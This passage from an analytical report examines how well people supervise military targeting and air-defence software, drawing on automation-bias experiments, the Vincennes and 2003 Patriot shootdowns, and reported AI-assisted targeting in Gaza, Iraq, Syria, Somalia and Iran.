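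The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to show people intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. People might defer to the AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because humans can be held accountable.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants in an experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky uses this result to criticize legal scholars who assume, often without evidence, that operators will approve whatever the software proposes. He also stresses that a single study has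 clear limits.

Of the five studies, this one is the most relevant in its choice of participants and its realistic software. It is strong evidence that military personnel do not automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. But a lower approval rate for AI amounts to algorithm aversion only if the software deserved more trust. Extra caution is warranted if the software's proposals are worse than the officers'. If they are equally good, the gap may come from trusting the officers too much, which the record from Kabul and Uruzgan gives some reason to worry about.

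The result for collateral damage raises a similar question. Soldiers' hesitation to let software kill bystanders protects civilians only if the officers are better than the software at finding out who is in a building, and approval rates don't measure that. If the software were more accurate, preferring the officers' proposals would put more civilians at risk.

### What explanations do

The gap between AI and human analysts closed when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. In the abstract, the researchers call this "explainable AI" and conclude that it reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging for an armed force that worries about soldiers ignoring good software.

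An explanation can make an operator more willing to accept recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones, so the benefit to people in the target area is less clear. Suppose software proposes a house as a command post and adds that three known fighters visited it last week. That detail helps the operator approve a lawful strike if the fighters met there to plan attacks, but it makes a mistaken recommendation more convincing if they were visiting a sick relative. Testing whether explanations improve targeting therefore requires measuring how they affect operators' responses to both right and wrong recommendations.

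According to a review of research on automation bias cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. This fits the finding from civilian research that explanations tend to help only when people also learn whether their decisions were right.

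The content of an explanation therefore matters more than its presence. It should give the operator a specific fact to check, not just a reason to agree. An explanation is most useful when checking that fact takes less time than assessing the target independently, because an operator with a long queue will otherwise accept the explanation without checking it.

Holbrook and colleagues propose other ways to make people think, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only if the operator asks for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. It is uncertain whether they would work for targeting, because in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment people gave an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

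### Labels that made no clear difference

In the fifth study, participants saw labels on a screen but neither asked for advice nor received a recommendation to strike. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran it in 2024 at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, with trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, and reported it in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Participants played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on foot. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

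In each clip, a stranger appeared near the colleagues and eventually produced an object. The object was a gun in half of the scenarios and a camera or phone in the rest. The stranger's clothing or gender also varied. The label on the screen, which imitated the output of object-recognition software, could be right, wrong or absent. The researchers counted a shot as correct if the stranger had a weapon.

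With 54 participants and clear video, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that people could see too well to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the video and tested another 27 participants. The labels again had no significant effect. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, so the blurring made the task harder.

The object the stranger held affected people's decisions much more than the label did. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when a stranger in military clothing had a wrong label, people decided correctly 93.7% of the time if the stranger had a rifle but only 32.1% of the time if the stranger had the camera. People would therefore have shot the stranger with the camera about two-thirds of the time, and about four-fifths of the time when the video was blurred. They made fewer mistakes with phones than with the camera, but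 still more than with guns, particularly when the picture was poor.

The researchers conclude the opposite, that participants tended to "hesitate when it comes to pulling the trigger". They base this on two figures from the clear video, 96.1% correct for holding fire and 68.9% correct for shooting, and treat the second as the share of armed strangers whom participants shot. But the chart groups the results by what participants decided, not by what they should have decided. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right and nearly a third of the shots were wrong.

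The accuracy figures support this second reading. If 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the shots were correct, an overall accuracy of 77.6% means that the trainees fired in about 68% of all decisions, although only half the scenarios called for it, and that they shot roughly 94% of the armed strangers, close to the model's estimate. They fired too readily rather than hesitating, mostly at an unusually shaped camera that the researchers had chosen because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects in war.

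Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both fears and hopes about such labels may be premature, at least in simple situations. That is a fair conclusion, but it does not prove that labels have no effect. With 81 participants in total, and only 27 for the blurred video, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one breakdown of the blurred results, people did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, almost certainly by chance.

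Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. Participants also stayed confident in their decisions, even when the decisions were wrong or the video was blurred. A correct label on the camera could have saved the person holding it only if the participant had been unsure enough to read the label.

### Why people deferred in some experiments and not in others

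| Study | Participants | What they could see for themselves | How they used the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 American adults | A symbol that had vanished | Reversed most answers when a robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | An aircraft, sometimes partly hidden | Relied on it most if they knew a little about AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | An aircraft they could compare with a guide | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians |
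| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Approved fewer strikes than with human analysts |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | A person holding an object | No significant effect |

Uncertainty is probably the main reason people deferred to the machine. They deferred most when the evidence had disappeared and they had only a shaky memory to go on. They relied much more on their own judgment when they could look at wings or hands. In the robot experiment, too, the people who gave way were those who had been less sure.

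People's responses to the advice depended on how unsure they felt, which is only loosely related to how likely they were to be wrong. In the robot experiment, people were somewhat more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones, so their doubts were at least partly useful. In Canberra, people were wrong about the camera but felt sure, so the labels had little chance to correct them. This is a problem for any system that relies on software to warn a confident operator. The strike cell in Kabul had spent eight hours becoming convinced about a white Corolla, and a small label reading "child" might have had to overcome that conviction.

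Feedback seems to affect whether trust lasts. Holbrook and colleagues did not tell participants about the robot's errors, and people kept deferring to advice that was no better than chance. The Australian trainees could see that some labels were wrong, and many stopped relying on the labels altogether. An armed force wants neither reaction. If the software mislabelled a camera, a good operator would trust it less for cameras but still trust it for tanks. To do this, operators need feedback detailed enough to show where the software fails, and a few obvious errors don't provide that.

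The effect of time is harder to isolate because none of the studies gave the same people the same evidence and varied only the deadline. Participants in the robot experiment saw each picture for less than a second and then had as long as they liked to decide, but they couldn't look at the symbol again. The aircraft rounds allowed seven or ten seconds. In Canberra, some trainees found 20 seconds so long that the task lacked urgency, and the researchers think this may have made them less dependent on the labels. It seems likely that extra time helps only when people still have something to examine.

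High stakes don't reliably make people suspicious of machines. Shereshevsky argues that people become reluctant to rely on algorithms when a lot is at stake, and the Israeli result for collateral damage fits that. But the robot experiment, which emphasized the deaths of children more than any of the others, produced the most deference. High stakes may make people look for the most trustworthy source available, which would explain both results. People might then prefer an intelligence officer to software, but prefer software to their own memory of a symbol that flashed by. This is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways.

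Students and online volunteers deferred most to the machine's advice, cadets deferred less, and serving personnel were wary of it. Expertise can't safely be credited for this pattern, because the cadets and personnel also had better evidence and different tasks. A fairer test would give experienced drone crews the vanishing-symbol task. If they also reversed most of their answers, the difference would be mainly due to the task, and experience would do little to prevent deference when the screen goes blank.

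These results also bear on the proposal that operators should record a judgement before they see the machine's advice. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments all did this, but it didn't keep the students from deferring to the machine, presumably because they had no evidence to support their first answer. In the experiment, a disagreement only led the same uncertain person to guess again. The record might still be valuable if a disagreement sent the case to someone with other information.

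### Long shifts, danger and hundreds of decisions

All of these experiments are short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the Canberra sessions lasted about 20 minutes. An operator in a war may review proposals twelve hours a day for months while sleeping badly. Boredom, fatigue and a long run of recommendations that all seemed fine can each make agreeing with the machine the easiest option. A participant who makes ten or twelve decisions has no time to develop a habit of agreeing.

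The advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas software that an armed force would want to buy might be wrong once in twenty or fifty proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice may therefore understate the rate for a system that has been right all week.

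None of the participants was in danger, and nobody died because of their answers. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task wasn't particularly stressful. Fear might make people accept any advice, or it might make them shoot before reading it, and these studies cannot show which. Participants could also refuse without a commander waiting for a strike. The Israeli personnel may have been sincerely wary of AI in the experiment and still have approved its proposals quickly in a unit that expected them to.

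Over-reliance can come from orders as well as from psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure is not showing a bias that training could correct. The studies also tested individuals, while a real strike may involve an analyst who prepares the file, an officer who approves it and a crew that fires, each of whom may assume that someone else has checked.

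The experiments also do not test errors of omission. In the aircraft experiments, participants always gave their own answer first and could revise it only after receiving advice, so the researchers couldn't measure what happens when software fails to flag a target or a child. The Canberra clips without labels come closer, but each showed one stranger in plain view. An operator in a town may have to watch dozens of people and decide which of them to look at, and the software may influence that decision most by not flagging some of them.

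Armed forces could study much of this during existing exercises. They could have crews work full shifts with the actual software, mix a small number of known errors into its output, and count how many errors the crews catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Some of the errors should be omitted alerts. They could also vary the queue, the deadline and the detail of the explanations between crews to see which of these makes a difference, and repeat the test after a month to see whether the crews had learned to judge the software or just to agree with it.

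## Air-defence shootdowns with people at the controls

In two well-documented air-defence failures, crews who believed they were under attack killed 293 people. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a threat and shot it down, even though their data about it was accurate. The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 believed wrong information about them.

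### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that tracked aircraft around the ship.

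| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded (nautical miles) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, civilian-type transponder code | Entered it as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out "possible" commercial aircraft |
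| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator's device queried transponders, which are radios that reply with a code, but only in an area he had to move by hand. He left that area on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

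Someone then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain, Will Rogers, was watching. Those screens couldn't show live altitude. Rogers's main air-defence adviser had a smaller console in front of him that could, but he passed on a colleague's shouted reports of a dive without checking it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

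### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The official investigation doesn't support the common claim, repeated by Kahn and colleagues, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Aegis recorded the right altitude, speed and code, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that identifying the type of aircraft was still "a matter for human judgment". The radar operators couldn't tell how large the aircraft was. The code suggested an airliner but didn't prove it, because Iranian military aircraft had used such codes too.

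The crew therefore had no correct assessment from Aegis to reject, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. They ignored good data, partly because an operator had trusted a misleading reading from another device.

### Forcing the facts into an expected story

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the gunboats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks.

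Once the crew had heard "F-14", ambiguous facts seemed to confirm it. The aircraft didn't answer warnings, although Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, which was unusual for an airliner but well within the corridor's limits. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the operator who reported the dive, under stress, may have unconsciously rejected figures that contradicted what he expected and replaced them with ones that fitted. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

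Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

Scenario fulfilment is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The operator may have called out only the distance, and his colleagues may have taken "15, 12, 10" for altitude in thousands of feet. A 1992 thesis hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, emphasizes organization and context rather than stress. Fogarty's findings give that view some support, since the officer coordinating the ship's air defence hadn't finished qualifying for the post and too many people were using the voice circuit.

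A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had much the same radar picture of the same aircraft. One of its officers had ordered a fire-control radar to lock on to the aircraft, but its captain correctly judged that it was no threat. Two of the crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. The comparison is rough, because the Sides had an easier decision. It was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

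### What might have saved Flight 655

The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about whether accurate information would have prevented the shootdown. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the correct altitude would probably have changed nothing, because the aircraft was still approaching, silent and unidentified, and could have attacked from where it was.

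At 20 miles, Rogers had refused his adviser's request to fire because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Since contrary evidence had swayed him then, he might also have held fire if the main screen had shown the word "climbing" in large letters, though he had less than a minute for the final decision. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the main screens.

Ronald Arkin cites the Vincennes as a failure of human judgement, but whether a fully automatic system would have done better depends on its rules for firing. If it fired at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings, it would have killed the same people. If it fired only when such an aircraft was also diving, it would have spared them, but it might have failed to stop a real attacker flying level.

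Changing air traffic would have been a surer remedy. Fogarty recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, since a ship's crew would be unlikely to see an aircraft that high as a threat. Keeping Flight 655 on the ground until the gun battle ended would almost certainly have saved it. Both measures needed Iran's cooperation, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it let the flight leave. His judgement deserves some caution because American officers were assessing their own side without Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder.

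### A friendly jet that looked like a missile

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and queried the Tornado's transponder, but got no reply. The transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's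 instruments didn't show.

The crew had about a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. They were in much the same position as the students who had to remember a vanished symbol when a robot contradicted them.

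The crew could have prevented the shot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, explains that an operator can stop a launch even in automatic mode and can abort a missile already in flight. He describes automatic mode as the Army's preferred setting, but according to the British summary the crew launched the missile, so it is unclear whether they approved the shot or only failed to stop it.

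### A safeguard that fired the missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire until someone readied them.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

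This arrangement nominally kept a human in the loop, since no missile could launch until a person gave an order. But the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do, so he never decided to attack anything.

In its public summary, the military said that two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but it gave no reason for the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

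### Training, default settings and the alternatives

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and had little practice in recognizing false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

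The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found the largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks but not to this war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few targets among so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny misclassification rate was likely to cause a death.

A fully automatic Patriot would very probably have shot down the Tornado too, because it would have applied the same criteria to the same aircraft, which was sending no identification signal. According to the British inquiry, a working transponder would have prevented the attack, and a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the aircraft as friendly. Waiting would probably also have prevented the attack, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that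 waits when the target really is a missile may lose its radar or be killed. Limiting the criteria to missiles Iraq was known to have would have avoided that risk if the intelligence was right, and would not have required better judgement from the operators.

Semi-automatic mode looks like the best remedy for the F/A-18 shootdown, because firing the missile would have required a separate decision. However, the crews believed the false track and might have approved the shot anyway. Full automation without the standby rule would only have removed a step.

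The physicist Theodore Postol, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, pointed out that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would have been sensible but not enough by itself, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley notes that no more ballistic missiles came either. The war therefore provides no evidence on whether a missile would have got through while a crew waited for permission.

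The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is doubtful, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. The Army has since added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

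### Why accident reports can't give an error rate

The error rate implied by the two Patriot shootdowns depends on what they are compared with. Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements, or 18%. Across 41,000 sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate far lower.

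None of these figures measures how well the operators supervised the machine, because accident reports contain only the errors they didn't correct. Measuring that would also require knowing how many they did correct. Patriot crews failed to stop two mistaken shootdowns in 2003. If they stopped no other mistaken attacks, they corrected none of the system's dangerous errors, but if they stopped 98 others, they corrected 98%.

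When an operator correctly decides not to fire, for example because a track is false, there is usually no inquiry and little record of the decision. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but without a count. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, only two of them to airliners. Those figures don't show how often a crew came close to firing, or what changed their minds.

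There are a few recorded cases of people making the right call. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly dismissed a computer warning of incoming American missiles. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) contrasts his case with the Tornado shootdown. It shows that a person can overrule a convincing computer warning, but Petrov was handling a nuclear warning, not an air-defence weapon, and people remember him because the stakes were extraordinary. The captain of the Sides also judged correctly, though nothing indicates that his ship was about to fire.

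A more recent case is ambiguous. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets for cruise missiles. They shot down one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. They also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Someone may have recognized it in time. According to a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, the inquiry found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly against a possible mistake. On the Vincennes, an officer did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

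An accurate account of a failure can depend on machine recordings. Crowe first said publicly that Flight 655 was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Aegis tapes later showed that this was wrong. Armed forces could review similar recordings from uneventful days to count the friendly aircraft that the system or its crew had marked as hostile, and to find out who noticed the mistake and how.

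## Human approval in Gaza, Iraq, Iran and Ukraine

An air-defence crew has to act before an incoming missile arrives. In Gaza, Iraq and Iran, armed forces have used software mostly to find people, buildings and vehicles, and commanders usually had some choice about how long to spend checking each one. Armies keep their targeting files secret, so it is hard to find out how long commanders spent, and most of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, official denials and outside investigators.

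### What Lavender and Gospel do

The Israeli army (IDF) has two well-known decision-support systems. Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects. According to an IDF statement (2024, last updated October 2026), Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection. An analyst then investigates them.

Lavender deals with people, and accounts of it conflict. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. At one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that such systems rank people and buildings by how likely they are to have ties to militant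 groups.

The IDF replies that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that an entry in it isn't enough to make someone a target. In its answer to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Both sides agree that Gospel makes suggestions but disagree about how well people check them. With Lavender, they also disagree about whether it makes suggestions at all.

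### Approvals in 20 seconds

According to Abraham, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, a source recalls spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. One intelligence source said they had "zero added-value as a human".

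These serious allegations come from people who say they did the work, but the sources are unnamed. The Guardian published similar accounts from the same sources (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so its report adds little independent confirmation.

The army calls the allegations false and describes a much longer process. A trained analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack. The army describes what its rules require but doesn't say how long analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because in both, software does a first search and a person follows it. Reviews could easily have been hasty even if the rules were good.

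If the 20-second figure is right, the number of people to check probably doesn't explain why the checks were so short. The source spoke of doing dozens of checks a day, and even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about 23 days. An army at war could have found that time, though half an hour may not be enough to establish who someone is. The officers may have had other duties, but a more likely reason for the short checks is that they weren't required to look further.

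Automation bias is also an uncertain explanation. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers.

### How much error and civilian harm the army accepted

A competing account of Gaza focuses more on the errors and civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept. Lavender was reportedly about 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats the claim that the army considered the 10% error rate tolerable. If one in ten of the 37,000 people Lavender marked was a mistake, it wrongly marked 3,700. A source also told reporters that the army allowed the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking target.

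To compare these two allowances, suppose an army strikes 100 men in their homes, ten of whom it has misidentified, and each strike also kills five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians. A perfect identity check would cancel ten strikes and save 60 civilians. Halving the bystanders killed per strike would save 250, even without better identity checks.

In this example, 85% of the dead are civilians, although 90% of the intended targets are lawful. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a Guardian investigation that used Israeli military data and found a similar share, 83%, for the whole Gaza war. The figures are close partly by chance, because the example's number of bystanders, five, is invented and people in Gaza died in many kinds of attack. The example still shows that a very high share of the dead can be civilians even when the list of targets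 is fairly accurate.

The Israeli army denies that it set in advance how many civilian deaths were permissible for a whole category of targets, and says it doesn't strike when it expects excessive harm. It also told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", according to NZ Herald. A critic in the same article thinks the army lowered its standards for civilian harm and that faster targeting then multiplied the effect. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023.

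The +972 article puts even more emphasis on human choices. It points out that no machine decided how much damage to do, and quotes the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, saying early in the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". This seems right about responsibility, but the software may still have mattered, because commanders can only apply a permissive rule to targets they have found. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether, without the software, an army in such a war would have caused much less destruction or would have attacked as many targets as its analysts could find.

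If the insiders are right, the software made some errors, officers were in a poor position to catch them, and command policy allowed both the short checks and the large number of bystander deaths. The policy probably did the most harm, because longer identity checks alone would still have left most of the people in those homes in danger.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three people. In al-Qaim, in western Iraq, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. He had gone outside his house because he heard noise overhead, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). His family needed two days to gather his remains.

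Later that month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose algorithms detect and track objects in satellite images, video and radar data. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes, and it sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence dated January 2025.

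Airwars, which records civilian harm, investigated the case with The Independent. If Moore's remark covered this strike, al-Rawi would be the first civilian any military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted attack. When the investigators asked about it, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first hard to rely on, because a lack of any indication is weak evidence if nobody recorded whether AI was used.

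Al-Rawi's death, the letter and Moore's remark are well established, but the use of AI in this strike is not. There is also slight doubt about whether he was a civilian, because one source in Airwars' record of the attack listed him among a militia's dead, though most said he belonged to no armed group.

The known facts fit several explanations. Software may have flagged a harmless car, or the car may have been a lawful target and whoever approved the strike either failed to see al-Rawi or accepted the risk to people nearby. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, so a software error is plausible but unproven.

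Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and finds that the assessors don't investigate the technology behind the choice of target. The agency that now runs Maven has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If strike files kept that label, along with a record of what the approving officer saw and decided, an investigator could at least rule out some of these explanations.

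### When software finds what people missed

Maven may have contributed to civilian deaths several years earlier. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the US raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

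If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat. That person made the decision during a raid, while most surveillance was trained on the compound. Without Maven, the men might have driven home unnoticed. Software that detects more objects gives people more chances to misjudge one, so it can increase wrongful attacks even if every detection is right. It can also find a real attacker whom everyone has missed, which is presumably what Maven's users wanted it to do.

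Shabibi also analysed US strikes in Somalia, where special forces began using Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm rose and saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. His findings count against confident claims that AI has already made targeting safer, but they are weak evidence that Maven caused the rise, because the US military hasn't disclosed which strikes used the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, so loose rules could account for some of the harm.

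### A thousand targets in a day

For the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. The system includes Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic.

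Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that about 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours. The Decoder gives roughly the same number for targets the system suggested that day. If both figures were exact and covered the same targets, people would have rejected almost none of the suggestions. More likely, the same round number is being used for both suggested and attacked targets. The number of rejected suggestions would be a much better indicator of human control, but it isn't public.

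Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to process large amounts of data but insisted that humans made the final decisions, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). The time available limits what such a decision can involve. A thousand reviews take 5.6 hours of work at 20 seconds each and 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

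Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency that runs Maven, said last year that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He has also praised a 20-person team at Fort Bragg for outperforming the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions in an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each:

| Time per review | Total work for 1,000 targets | Time for each of 20 reviewers |
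|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 72 seconds | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 25 hours |

The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets in Iran or how long they spent. But half an hour per target would have totaled 500 hours, which is only about 63 eight-hour shifts. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so reviewers could have done much of this work in the preceding weeks for fixed targets such as naval bases. Spending half an hour on each target would have been much harder for mobile launchers that appeared on the day.

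### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, according to Egypt Independent, though some other counts are lower.

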